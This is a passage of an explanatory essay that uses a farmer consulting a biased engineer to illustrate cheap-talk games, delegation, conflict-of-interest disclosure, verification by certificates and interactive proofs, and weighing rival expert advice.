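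The farmer's expected loss is about 0.016, compared with 1/12 (about 0.083) if she ignored him and dug to 50 centimetres. Her typical error (the square root of the expected loss) falls from 29 centimetres to about 13, which is still far more than the 5 centimetres they disagree about. This error hurts the engineer as much as it hurts her, because his expected loss is hers plus b squared. He would therefore gladly commit to telling the truth if he could.

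There are other equilibria. If the farmer ignores everything the engineer says, he may as well talk nonsense, and if he talks nonsense, she is right to ignore him. Game theorists call this babbling, and it is always an equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd when the players share a language and some interests. They argue that people start from what words usually mean, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Wolitzky reports a more formal argument, by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, for expecting the equilibrium with the most categories. An engineer who wants a deeper channel than the farmer does should be able to convince her that hardly any channel is needed, since he would not say so if it were false. In the babbling equilibrium he would want to do this when the best depth was 0, because he would rather have no channel than one of 50 centimetres. With the three categories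 he would not, because he wants 5 centimetres and saying "shallow" gets him 6.7.

A larger bias allows fewer categories. Three are possible only if b is below 1/12, and two only if it is below 1/4. At 1/4, the upper category would have to be a metre wider than the lower one, so the farmer can learn nothing from what the engineer says.

That limit applies to a single message. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) shows that a long conversation can do better when the bias is between 1/8 and about 0.35, and that the result improves with length. Random disturbance can also help. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) reports earlier work in which messages sometimes went astray, which almost always left both sides better off.

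### Obeying him instead

The farmer could also let the engineer dig to whatever depth he likes. Dessein analysed this kind of delegation in 2002, as Moreno de Barreda notes. The engineer knows the best depth and digs 5 centimetres deeper, so the farmer's loss is always b squared, or 0.0025. That is less than a sixth of her loss when she interprets his advice. He no longer has anyone to mislead, so he uses everything he knows, and her only loss comes from his bias.

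Obeying him is also better for her than interpreting his message at every larger bias for which that single message is informative. With two categories, her expected loss from interpreting is 1/48 plus b squared, and with more categories the bias adds more than b squared to that loss.

| Engineer's bias | Loss if she interprets one message | Loss if she obeys him |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
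| 10 cm | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 20 cm | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 27 cm | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 35 cm | 0.083 | 0.123 |

For biases between 0.25 and about 0.289, she should let the adviser decide how deep to dig, even though she can learn nothing from his advice. He knows that she will correct for his bias, and with a bias this large, even vague advice isn't credible. If he decides the depth, he uses what he knows, and she loses less from his digging too deep than she would from her own ignorance. Above 0.289, b squared exceeds 1/12 and she does better to dig to 50 centimetres without him.

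All this requires her to give up the decision for good. If she asks him for a depth but does the digging herself, she will want to take off 5 centimetres, he will expect that, and they are back to three vague words. Even a right to reject his depth and dig to 50 centimetres instead causes trouble. If he asks for 57, she can infer that the best depth is 52, and she will refuse because 50 is closer. He will therefore ask for slightly more than 60, which she would accept if she took it as a sign that the best depth was above 55. But if he makes that request even when the best depth is 52, she can no longer infer that from it.

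She can, however, safely set a limit in advance. With a bias of 5 centimetres, the best limit is 95 centimetres, because he reaches it only when the best depth is above 90, and 95 is the midpoint between 90 and 100. This limit reduces her loss only slightly, but limits matter more when the bias is large. If she always sets the limit at 1 − b metres, letting him choose is better for her than ignoring him for any bias below half a metre.

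The farmer from the previous section, who fears losing twice what she could gain, lacks this advantage because she doesn't know the engineer's bias. Suppose her trust is 0.6, and a self-serving engineer has bias b while a shared-goal one has none. Her expected loss from obeying him without a limit is then 0.4 × b², which is less than her loss from ignoring him only if b is below about 0.46. So she can hand the decision to someone she doubts only if she can bound how far apart their wishes might be.

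### When the bias itself is unknown

An engineer who shares the farmer's goal has a bias of 0, so she could believe him to the centimetre, but only if she were certain that he shared it. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, prove that if investors have any uncertainty about whether an analyst's interests match theirs, he cannot fully disclose what he knows. In equilibrium, recommendations then fall into categories such as those brokers use. Under certain conditions, analysts who share the investor's interests can credibly convey bad news about a stock, but they can never credibly convey good news.

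The same thing happens on the farm. Suppose the farmer's trust is 0.6, a self-serving engineer has a bias of 30 centimetres, and the equilibrium has two messages. A shared-goal engineer says "shallow" when the best depth is less than about 40 centimetres, but a self-serving one says it only when the best depth is less than about 10. Hearing "shallow" therefore raises her trust to about 0.85, while "deep" lowers it to about 0.5. She digs to 18 centimetres after "shallow" and to 63 after "deep". If she had known that the engineer who said "deep" shared her goal, she would have dug to 70.

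So she can learn something from cheap talk about whose side he is on, though only indirectly. Both engineers would make the same claim about their loyalty, so her evidence is his recommendation, because one would recommend a shallow channel more often than the other.

If advisers had to declare their interests, an engineer with no share in any mill could speak precisely and be believed. But Li and Madarász (2008), in *When Mandatory Disclosure Hurts*, compared compulsory disclosure of an adviser's bias with leaving it hidden, and found that in many cases hiding it can make both parties better off.

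The reason is easiest to see when advisers may be biased in either direction. Suppose half the engineers want the channel 30 centimetres deeper than is best for the farmer, because of the mill, and half want it 30 centimetres shallower, because they own land beside the loop. If they had to declare their bias, neither kind could tell her anything with a single message, since 30 centimetres is above the limit of 25, and she would lose 0.083 on average.

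If she doesn't know which kind of engineer she has, two messages can work. She digs to 34 centimetres when she hears "shallow" and 66 when she hears "deep". The mill's engineer says "deep" whenever the best depth is above 20 centimetres, and the landowner's engineer says it only when the best depth is above 80. The two distortions partly cancel in her estimate, so she reacts moderately to both messages. Her expected loss falls to about 0.058, and the engineers do better too.

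Now suppose she finds out that her engineer has a share in the mill. "Deep" from him means only that the best depth is above 20 centimetres, so she would dig to 60, and "shallow" means that it is below 20, so she would dig to 10. But "shallow" now appeals to him much less, so he will say it only when the best depth is below 5 centimetres. She adjusts again, to 52.5 for "deep" and 2.5 for "shallow". He then prefers to say "deep" whatever the best depth is, so his advice is worthless. Moreno de Barreda explains this line of work in the same way, saying that a decision-maker who is unsure of the bias reacts less strongly to the message.

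Disclosing a conflict of interest can also hurt the decision-maker when the adviser has no information to give. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) considers advisers who may not know the state of the world but can prove it if they do. When an adviser with an unknown bias keeps silent, the decision-maker reads little into it and acts on her average expectation. When she knows that he favours high actions, she suspects him of hiding a low state, and so chooses too low an action if he simply doesn't know. The paper lists a small bias among the conditions under which mandatory disclosure hurts her. Kartal and Tremewan (2018) mention a simpler worry raised by opponents of disclosure, that people may dismiss truthful advice once they hear of a financial tie.

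These results do not justify secrecy. Where many advisers are unbiased, disclosure frees them from suspicion, and that may matter more than what biased advisers can no longer convey. In Chung and Harbaugh's experiment, consultants who were paid the same whatever they recommended gave much worse advice when clients did not know how they were paid. Li and Liu (2024) reviewed the theory and the experiments, and they call the policy lessons they draw preliminary.

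Disclosure is also more useful when the adviser has several things to compare. In Wolitzky's example, a seller earns the same from either of two goods, and the buyer will take at most one. Each good is worth between 0 and 1 to her, and so is her alternative, whose value only she knows. If the seller says nothing, she buys with probability 1/2. If he says which good is better, she expects it to be worth 2/3 and buys with probability 2/3. He has no reason to lie about which is better, because he would like her to think highly of both goods and ranking one higher lowers her opinion of the other.

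Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2008) show in *Clearly Biased Experts* that some such comparison remains credible even if the adviser favours one of the options, provided that the decision-maker knows exactly how he values them and that his wishes do not depend on the truth. She discounts his praise for the favoured option just enough to remove his incentive to lie. Wolitzky questions how robust this is, because an adviser who gains equally from every message has no more reason to tell the truth than to lie, and a slight private preference could decide what he says.

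Learning more about the stream can also leave the farmer with less advice. Moreno de Barreda gives an example where the best action is 0, 1/2 or 1, each equally likely, and the adviser's bias is 1/3. If the decision-maker has no information of her own, she can get him to reveal whether the best action is 0, because a lie would lead her to choose 3/4, which is too high even for him. Her expected loss is then 1/24, or about 0.042. Now suppose she has a private measurement that is right 70% of the time. If the best action is 0 and the adviser denies it, her measurement will usually lead her to choose 1/2, which is closer to what he wants than 0 is. He therefore lies, and she stops listening to him. With only her measurement, her expected loss rises to about 0.071, so she would be better off if she could promise not to measure.

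### What the farmer has to know already

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the decision-maker lacks one fact but understands everything else. She knows how likely each state is, what she would want to do in it, and what the adviser would want. Even when she doesn't know the adviser's bias, she knows which biases are possible and how common each is. Without this knowledge, she could not work out that "medium" means 30 centimetres.

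Suppose she is sure that the engineer's bias is 5 centimetres when it is really 30. She interprets his messages by the table of three categories, and he takes advantage of this. He never says "shallow", and he says "deep" whenever the best depth is above about 22 centimetres, which makes her dig to 73. Her expected loss is about 0.061, nearly four times what she thinks it is but still less than the 0.083 she would lose by ignoring him. Obeying him would have been better than interpreting his messages if his bias had really been 5 centimetres, but with a bias of 30 it would have raised her loss to 0.09.

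The model also requires her to know every option. Someone who can imagine a channel of 70 centimetres can imagine one of 80, but she may not know of most channel designs. Auster and Pavoni's decision-maker is in this position, since she can permit only the actions she has heard of. We can work out the effect of their adviser's silence for the farm.

Suppose the possible designs for the loop lie on a scale from 0 to 1 according to how much water they carry. The best design is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and the engineer's bias is 0.2. If the farmer knew all the designs, she would let him choose any up to 0.8, and her expected loss would be about 0.029. But before he surveys the land, he tells her only about the designs up to 0.7 and a single larger one at 0.89. Her expected loss is 0.0317 if she permits only the designs up to 0.7 and 0.0313 if she also permits the larger one,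 so she permits it. Her expected loss is then higher than it would have been under the limit of 0.8, while his is about half as large.

Everything he told her was true, and she responded to it correctly. The harm is small here because she still knew most of the designs, his bias, and what each design would do to her field. A farmer who has heard of only two designs has far less protection. She also can't discount his proposal in the way Crawford and Sobel's model requires, because she can't think of the other proposals he might have made.

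## Checking the plan itself

So far, the farmer has tried to judge the plan by what the engineer says and what he stands to gain. She could also test the plan directly, which sometimes takes far less skill than drawing one up.

### When checking is easier than finding

Suppose someone asks you for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 1,022,117. The obvious method is to divide by each prime in turn, which succeeds at the 169th prime, 1,009. If a friend tells you the answer is 1,009 × 1,013, you can confirm it with one multiplication, without trusting him or knowing how he found it. The difference in effort between finding the answer and checking it grows with the size of the numbers. A computer can multiply two 200-digit primes in an instant, but no published method would let ordinary computers recover them from the product in any reasonable time.

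Similarly, solving a sudoku puzzle may take an hour, but anyone can check a completed grid in a few minutes by looking for repeated digits in its rows, columns and boxes. The two factors and the completed grid are both certificates, which are evidence for a claim that a weak checker can verify regardless of who supplies it.

A certificate supports only the claim it was made for. The completed grid proves that the puzzle has a solution, but not that it has only one. Similarly, a calculation might convince the farmer that the loop will keep her field dry without ruling out a cheaper plan that would also work.

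### Testing a claim by asking questions

A weak checker can also test some claims for which nobody knows a short certificate, using what computer scientists call an interactive proof. A powerful prover, who may be dishonest, makes a claim, and a weak verifier asks him questions that depend on coin tosses.

Suppose the engineer says that the clay at the top of the meadow differs from the clay lower down, but the farmer can see no difference. She fills a jar from each place, tosses a coin behind the barn to choose one, and brings it out to ask him where the clay came from. If he can tell the two apart, he will be right every time. If they are the same, he can only guess, with one chance in two of being right. She then repeats the test with a new toss each time. A bluffer has one chance in 1,024 of getting ten answers right out of ten, and about one in a million of getting twenty out of twenty.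 Being cleverer than she is does not help him, because he would have to predict the coin. She hides the toss because, if he saw it, he could pass even if the clays were the same.

This works because a false claim makes him wrong half the time. Most false documents are harder to catch. If one line in a 10,000-line calculation is wrong, the farmer has a 1% chance of finding it by checking a hundred lines at random.

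More powerful interactive proofs get round this by turning the claim into algebra. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 points. If the engineer claims that two such polynomials are the same, the farmer can pick one of a million numbers at random and compare their values there. If the polynomials differ even slightly, their values differ at almost every number she could pick, so she has at most one chance in 10,000 of missing it. With a sufficiently able prover, a verifier with limited computing power could in principle check that one side can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves, even though a list of replies to every possible defence would be far too long to read.

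### What the farmer must specify first

All these methods require stating the claim exactly before checking it. Even the jar test can fail if one jar has a scratched lid, because the engineer's correct answers may then prove only that the jars differ. Sudoku avoids this problem because the only goal is to satisfy the rules, so a grid that does so cannot be a bad solution.

Most real plans have no such rules. The farmer wants a dry field, but she would have to say how much water she can accept, for how long, and in how severe a flood. She also wants her well to stay clean and her barn to stay standing. If she leaves the well off her list, the engineer can satisfy every condition and still ruin the well, and a self-serving engineer has a reason to look for omissions like this. If she has never heard of groundwater, she cannot write a condition to protect it.

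Even a complete list would not show how the stream behaves. A proof that the loop keeps the field dry would apply to a mathematical model, and only measurements can show whether that model fits the meadow. The farmer can therefore expect proof for some parts of the plan, such as whether the costs add up, but must judge the rest on weaker evidence.

### When silence is bad news

The engineer holds most of that evidence, such as soil reports and flood records, and decides what to show her. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that he may end up revealing everything if he can withhold a report but cannot forge one.

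Grossman imagines a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing, or say something vague like "at least six", but he may not lie. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, she should conclude that the box is empty. The seller can foresee this, so he states the true number. The argument does not depend on competition or reputation, because the seller has no competitors and will never deal with the buyer again.

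Suppose the engineer's survey shows that the loop is worth 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 to the farmer, each equally likely. She knows he has a survey and wants her to think well of the loop. If she took his silence to mean the average, 6, he would show her an 8 or a 10. Silence would then mean 2, 4 or 6, which average 4, so he would also show her a 6. That would leave 2 and 4, which average 3, so he would show her a 4 too. Silence can then only mean 2. Economists call this unraveling.

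Milgrom points out that this relies on a strong assumption, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the information itself. If the farmer cannot tell whether the engineer has done a survey, the engineer's silence may mean only that he hasn't done one.

She must also be able to understand what he shows her. Grossman notes that a doctor might have to give a patient four years of medical training to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers. The doctor could instead say he is the world's best ulcer doctor, which is quick to say but hard to verify.

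Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's observations. In equilibrium, the seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model has a lower lifetime cost than some of its competitors. Every figure on such a chart can be correct even if the chart omits a cheaper furnace.

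Such selection can greatly weaken the evidence the farmer sees. Suppose she gives the loop a 0.6 chance of holding water. Each test pit independently has a 0.5 chance of showing dense clay if the loop will hold, and a 0.2 chance if it will leak. The engineer has dug twenty pits, and she has time to inspect three. If he chooses the three and they all show dense clay, her estimate rises only to about 0.65, because a leaky site would have at least three such pits 79% of the time. If she chooses three at random and they all show dense clay, her estimate rises to about 0.96.

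### Evidence she has never heard of

Unraveling also requires the farmer to notice what is missing. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021) show in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* that unraveling can fail when people are unaware of some kinds of information.

*Disclosure under Unawareness* (Li and Schipper, 2017) gives an example in which a good has a quality of 2 or 3 and also has either feature a or feature b. At quality 2, the buyer should buy one unit if the good has feature a and two if it has feature b. A buyer who knows about the features but is told only that the quality is 2 should suspect feature a and buy one. A buyer who has never heard of the features buys two. If the good has feature a, her payoff is then 8 instead of 14, while the seller earns $8 instead of $4. He has told her nothing false, and she can't infer anything from his silence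 because she doesn't know there was anything to mention.

Li and Schipper tested this with participants who played fifteen rounds in which only quality varied. In the sixteenth round, the experimenters told either both players or only the seller about the feature. As predicted, unraveling was less common when only the seller knew. But the difference was only marginally significant in this preliminary draft, and Li and Schipper say settling the issue will take further work.

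An adviser sometimes gains by telling the decision-maker about a possibility she has not thought of. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a buyer who is unaware of some of the costs her contractor might have. If she is unaware only of high costs, every contractor with such costs will tell her about them, because otherwise she would not offer him a contract worth taking. No contractor will tell her if she is unaware only of low costs, because the news would make them all look expensive. For example, an engineer will readily explain that buried rock could raise the cost of digging, but he will not mention a new machine that could halve it. His openness about the rock is no evidence that he has told her about every saving. A rival engineer might tell her about the machine.

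### An imperfect check

Suppose the farmer finds a rough test for drawings that passes 90% of superior plans and 20% of self-serving ones. Her trust is 0.6, and as before, shared-goal engineers bring superior plans and self-serving engineers bring harmful ones. Of a hundred engineers, sixty bring superior plans, and fifty-four of those pass. Forty bring self-serving plans, and eight of those pass. So

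trust after a pass = 54 / (54 + 8) ≈ 0.87

If the plan fails the check, her trust drops to 6/38, or about 0.16. The gain is still 10 and the loss 20, so her threshold for accepting is still 2/3. She should therefore accept plans that pass and refuse the others. This gives her 0.54 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 3.8 on average, compared with 0 without a check and 6 with a perfect one.

Now suppose the self-serving engineer can run the same test at home. He draws ten variants of the loop, each of which fills the millpond and has an independent 20% chance of passing, and he submits one that passes. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so he succeeds 89% of the time. A shared-goal engineer still submits the one plan he thinks best. After a pass, the farmer's trust is now

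0.54 / (0.54 + 0.4 × 0.89) ≈ 0.60

This is what it was before the test. She has learned almost nothing from the pass and should refuse the plan.

| Variants the self-serving engineer tries | Chance that at least one passes | Trust after a pass | Average result of accepting every plan that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.87 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.79 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.60 | −1.7 |
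| 20 | 99% | 0.58 | −2.5 |

With five variants, the test is almost useless to her. With twenty, a pass slightly lowers her trust, because one in ten superior plans fails the test and hardly any self-serving engineer's plan now does. The same test has lost its value because the adviser became better at searching for plans that pass it.

A stricter test helps less as the engineer makes more private attempts. If it passed 2% of self-serving plans and 90% of superior ones, a pass after ten attempts would raise her trust to about 0.88, but a pass after a hundred would leave it at about 0.61. To keep up with his search, she must reduce the rate at which the test passes self-serving plans roughly in proportion to the number of attempts he can make.

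In an interactive proof such as the test with the jars, each extra question halves a bluffer's chance of passing, so only ten extra questions are needed to offset about a thousand times as many attempts. An exact certificate is safer still, because a false claim has no valid certificate to find. For example, no amount of searching will turn up two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is prime.

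The calculation assumes that the variants pass or fail independently. Ten versions of the loop that differ only slightly would probably share the same faults, so the engineer would gain less from trying them all. But if he understands how the test works, he can look for faults it misses and design the loop around them instead of varying the plan blindly. The more capable he is, the fewer attempts he will need.

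### Keeping the search away from the check

The engineer could search for a plan that would pass the test because he could run the test himself. If the farmer keeps the test secret, he has to submit a plan without knowing whether it will pass, and a pass again raises her trust to 0.87. But each time she rejects a plan and lets him try again, he learns something about the test, and he may be able to guess the rest from the plans she has accepted.

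A random check can work even when the method is known. The farmer can tell the engineer that she will inspect three of his twenty pits, as long as he cannot predict which three. This works well when a bad plan has many visible faults. But if a plan breaks only one of her twenty conditions, checking three at random has a 15% chance of catching it.

A decision-maker can make up for a low chance of detecting lies by penalising those she catches. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) analyses advisers who can lie but face a penalty for it, for instance because of random audits. In the equilibria it studies, almost every adviser exaggerates, and the decision-maker allows for this. When an adviser has only a modest case, she can infer the truth from the inflated claim. Advisers with the strongest cases have no room to exaggerate further, so they make the same claims as one another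 and she cannot fully tell them apart. Heavier penalties reduce this problem but never quite remove it.

What an adviser loses by lying can also change who should make the decision. With cheap talk, delegating the decision to the adviser was better than asking for advice unless the adviser's bias was large. In Kartik's main example, once the adviser loses enough by lying, asking for advice can be better whatever the size of the bias.

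The farmer can also check how the engineer produced the plan. If she could confirm that he had tested only one drawing, a pass would be as strong evidence as it was at first. She might ask him to leave a sealed copy of the plan with a notary before he sees the test, or have him agree on a rule for choosing the route before he surveys the meadow. She only needs to stop him from selecting plans by whether they pass her test. She should still let him consider many plans, since that is how he finds a superior one.

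However, she can't easily verify what the adviser did at home. He can write a tidy notebook afterwards, and if she tests notebooks, he can search for a history that passes her test. She might learn more by inspecting the adviser's own workings, if that is possible.

### Permitting only some kinds of plan

The farmer can also limit the engineer's search by announcing in advance which plans she will consider. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) studies a decision-maker who can verify what a proposed project is like but doesn't know which others were available to the adviser. The adviser proposes whichever permitted project he likes best. An earlier draft of the article (Armstrong and Vickers, 2008) shows that if he sometimes has more than one project to choose from, she should forbid some projects that would benefit her, because he may then propose one that benefits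 her more.

*A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance* has an example, inspired by their work, that applies to the farm. A loop is always possible and is worth 9 to the engineer and 10 to the farmer. A pond is worth 7 to the engineer and 100 to the farmer, but it is possible only 70% of the time, and only he knows when. If she permits both, he always proposes the loop, and she gets 10. If she bans the loop, he proposes the pond whenever he can, and she averages 70.

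She can do slightly better by committing to accept the loop at random half the time. Proposing the loop is then worth only 4.5 to him, so he still prefers the pond when it is possible. When the pond is not possible, she gets the loop half the time, which raises her average to 71.5. Both rules work only if she sticks to them even when the loop is the only plan on offer and she would like to accept it.

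The 2008 draft also shows how strict the rule should be. The more a project benefits the adviser, the further above break-even it must leave the decision-maker. Under certain conditions, she should also permit a smaller share of projects when he has more to choose from, because he is then more likely to have one that suits him and only just satisfies the rule. The farmer tightened her test for a similar reason. But if the adviser has to work to find projects, the decision-maker may need to permit some that harm her slightly, so that he keeps looking.

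In these models, the decision-maker can judge any project once the adviser proposes it. The farmer can't judge the loop, but she can limit the engineer to kinds of plan she can check, such as a pond whose water level she can read on a post. This excludes superior plans she can't check, but at her present trust of 0.6 she would refuse those anyway. She therefore loses nothing by ruling them out, and the engineer can spend his time on plans she might accept.

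Suppose the best plan she can check reliably would gain her 6 instead of 10, and she can recognise and refuse every self-serving one. If she insists on checkable plans, she gains 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 on average. That is slightly less than the 3.8 from the imperfect test, but a self-serving engineer cannot reduce it by trying more variants. She does better on average to keep this restriction until her trust reaches about 0.83, and to accept the uncheckable plan above that.

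## Hearing rival advisers

The farmer can pay a second engineer to look at the drawing of the loop. Suppose he says the loop will silt up within two winters and leave her field as wet as before, and offers to draw her something better. She still knows no hydraulics, and she now has conflicting advice from two engineers who each have something to gain.

### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman wrote his paper on experts about people in her position. His novice has no opinions in the field that she would rely on, and she cannot become an expert before she has to choose. He lists five kinds of evidence she could use: the arguments the two experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two by people qualified to judge them (including degrees and licences), signs of interest or bias, and the two experts' past records, which he thinks may be her best source.

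Most of what the engineers say to each other will be esoteric, meaning that she cannot tell whether it is true. But she can notice that one of them answers every objection while the other does not answer objections to his own plan. Goldman calls the first engineer's advantage dialectical superiority and treats it as a fallible sign of greater expertise. He puts much less weight on speed and polish, because a well-coached witness can have both without knowing much.

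A second expert's agreement is weaker evidence the more he relies on the first. Suppose the farmer gives the loop an even chance of working, and any engineer judges such plans correctly 70% of the time. One favourable verdict raises her estimate to 0.7, and a second, independent one raises it to about 0.84. If the second engineer is a pupil of the first and repeats whatever he says, her estimate stays at 0.7, even though the pupil is right as often as his teacher. If the pupil repeats his teacher half the time and otherwise works the answer out for himself, her estimate rises to about 0.75.

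Goldman proves the general rule that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. His agreement can still count if he starts from the first expert's reasons, as long as he checks them for flaws and would have reported any he found. A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. If two independent engineers favour the loop and ten disciples of a single teacher oppose it, the ten count as one adviser, and the farmer's estimate should be 0.7.

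Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999) on the effect of interests. They compared published studies of new cancer drugs and found that 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This does not prove that the money distorted the findings, since companies may have funded studies of their more promising drugs. A reader who knows nothing else about two conflicting reports should still trust the one without company funding more.

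### The expertise that choosing takes

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) accepts that these are the right things to look for, but argues that using them well takes expertise the novice lacks. A skilled debater working for an industry will often answer objections more smoothly than a real expert. Agreement counts only if the experts are suitably independent. But scientists rightly depend on one another all the time, and only someone who knows the field can tell when they do so too much. If the novice turns to people who appraise experts, she has to decide which appraisers to trust.

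A layperson can't reliably choose between advisers by their interests or track records either. Climate scientists and their opponents accuse each other of being swayed by money, and she would need to know how research works to judge whose incentives distort their views more. A mechanic's record of fitting brake pads that work well shows that he can do the job, but it doesn't show that the old pads needed replacing.

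Levy compares the novice who settles such a dispute to an expert who makes judgments in a field outside his own (philosophers call this epistemic trespassing). In his view, people use Goldman's criteria only to extend the trust they already have. Using the same criterion, someone who trusts the universities will trust a professor, and someone who thinks the universities are corrupt will not.

Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, is more hopeful, although he too gives dialectical skill little weight because a quack may have as much of it as an expert. He recommends that laypeople first trust science as an institution that selects competent people, unless they learn that it has stopped working properly, and then follow the consensus among those people. This is good advice about vaccines, but it doesn't help the farmer, because there is no scientific consensus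 about her meadow. Levy could accept much of this advice, because it starts from trust in an institution. When Vu Duc, Hiernaux and Sartenaer charged him with radical scepticism, he answered in *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026) that he accepts that novices can learn from experts and be justified in what they learn, and doubts only that the criteria can provide the grounding Goldman wanted.

The farmer doesn't need that grounding. Her trust in the first engineer was 0.6 and her threshold was 2/3, so a sign that shared-goal advisers give only a third more often than self-serving ones would be enough to change her decision. Levy's argument is stronger when a self-serving adviser knows which signs she looks for and makes sure to show them.

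Levy mentions the best reply to his argument in a footnote. Deciding between two answers may take less expertise than finding one, because the novice can build on what the experts agree about. Suppose both engineers agree that slow water drops its silt and that the loop will stay clear if it falls at least 20 centimetres along its length. One says it falls 30 and the other says 10. The farmer can hire a level and measure the fall in an afternoon. She could not have known beforehand to measure it, and neither engineer would have had much reason to tell her if she had asked only him.

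### Setting one bias against another

The novice in Goldman's account looks for signs of which adviser knows more. Economists usually assume that both advisers know the answer, and ask whether their interests can lead them to reveal it.

In the channel example, the best depth for the farmer could be anywhere between 0 and 1 metre. The mill's engineer wants the channel 20 centimetres deeper than that best depth. Suppose the second engineer owns land beside the loop and wants it 20 centimetres shallower, and the farmer knows both biases. Either engineer alone could give her only a vague message.

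In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study a decision-maker who consults two fully informed advisers in turn, each of whom hears what the other says. She never gains by consulting both instead of one if they are biased in the same direction, but always gains if their biases are opposed. One round of advice still doesn't reveal everything the advisers know, but a longer debate in which they can rebut each other may.

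In a simple version for the farm, the mill's engineer speaks first and says whether the best depth is more or less than half a metre. If he says more, he names a figure, and the landowner's engineer may object by naming a shallower one. The farmer accepts the objection only if the new figure is at least 40 centimetres shallower, which is twice the objector's bias. Otherwise she digs to the first figure.

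Suppose the best depth is 70 centimetres and the mill's engineer says so. The landowner's engineer would like 50, but he can object only by naming 30 or less, which is no closer to 50 than 70 is, so he keeps quiet. If the mill's engineer says 80 instead, the landowner's engineer can name 40, which is only 10 centimetres from what he wants. The mill's engineer then gets a channel of 40 centimetres, when telling the truth would have got him 70.

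This fails for shallow channels. If the best depth is 30 centimetres and the mill's engineer says 35, a credible objection would have to name a depth below zero. So when the mill's engineer says the best depth is below half a metre, the two engineers swap roles. The landowner's engineer names the figure, and the mill's engineer may rebut it with one at least 40 centimetres deeper. Both then do best to tell the truth at every depth. If the margin is always twice the bias, the procedure works for opposed biases of up to 25 centimetres, the point at which a single adviser's message becomes worthless.

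It also depends on exact knowledge. Suppose the best depth is 70 centimetres and the mill's engineer says 70, but the landowner's engineer mismeasured and thinks it is 67. He takes the honest figure for an exaggeration and names 30, because that now brings him closer to what he wants. The farmer digs to 30, so a 3-centimetre error in one survey leaves her channel 40 centimetres too shallow.

If the second engineer also owned part of the mill, he would have no reason to object to an exaggeration that suited him too. The farmer might still get the truth by having each engineer write down a depth in private and digging to the lower figure. If each expects the other to write the truth, neither gains by lying, because she will ignore a higher figure and a lower one would give them both a shallower channel. But if they meet the evening before, they can agree to add 20 centimetres each. The method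 works only if she can keep them apart or if neither trusts the other to keep such a bargain. Engineers with opposed biases have less to bargain about, because any change in depth that pleases one displeases the other.

### Advisers biased about different things

Most plans have more than one feature, which can help the decision-maker. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that when the unknown has several dimensions and she can consult more than one adviser, full revelation is generically possible, however large the conflict of interest.

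Suppose the farmer needs to know how deep and how wide to dig. The mill's engineer wants the channel half a metre too deep but the right width. The second engineer, who sells stone lining, wants it half a metre too wide but the right depth. She should ask the mill's engineer only about the width and the seller of stone only about the depth. Each then influences only the measurement he wants her to get right, so both tell the truth, however large their biases are.

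An adviser's bias need not be confined to one feature. Suppose an engineer wants the channel deeper and wider than she does, by the same amount in each dimension. He has no bias for or against making it deeper and narrower by equal amounts, so she can use his report to decide how far to go in that direction. She can then use the second adviser's report to decide how far to go in another direction, in which that adviser has no bias. Together, the two reports determine both depth and width.

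This is possible unless the two biases lie along the same line. An earlier version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* states that linearly independent ideal points for the advisers are sufficient when losses grow with the square of the distance and the advisers report simultaneously. If both engineers want only a deeper channel, she can trust them about its width but not its depth.

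Imprecise measurement also causes trouble here. Suppose the seller of stone can only estimate the best depth, and channels that should be wide usually should be deep too. The farmer will then want to use the width the mill's engineer reports to improve her estimate of the depth. But once she does that, the engineer can get a deeper channel by overstating the width, so she can no longer trust his report. To keep him honest, she would have to commit to ignoring what his report tells her about the depth.

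Both methods also require her to know which way each adviser is biased. If she mixes up their biases and asks the mill's engineer about the depth, she gives him control over the one thing he wants to distort.

### Paying greedy doctors

The advisers in these models care about what the decision-maker does, but in a thought experiment called the Greedy Doctor, they care only about their fees. A rich woman who knows no medicine wants a doctor to tell her each month whether she is healthy or needs treatment. The doctor can find out, and she must decide how to pay him. She can't check his verdict, so her payments can depend only on what he says.

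If a patient pays her doctor for each illness he finds, he will always report one, and he will always call her healthy if she pays for clean bills of health instead. A flat fee gives him no reason to examine her, because he earns the same whatever he says.

She might hire a second doctor and pay both whenever they agree, but then both can say "treatment" every month. A better rule gives them different interests by paying Doctor A only when both say "healthy" and Doctor B only when both say "treatment". If she is ill in half of the months and both doctors tell the truth, they always agree, and each earns a fee half the time.

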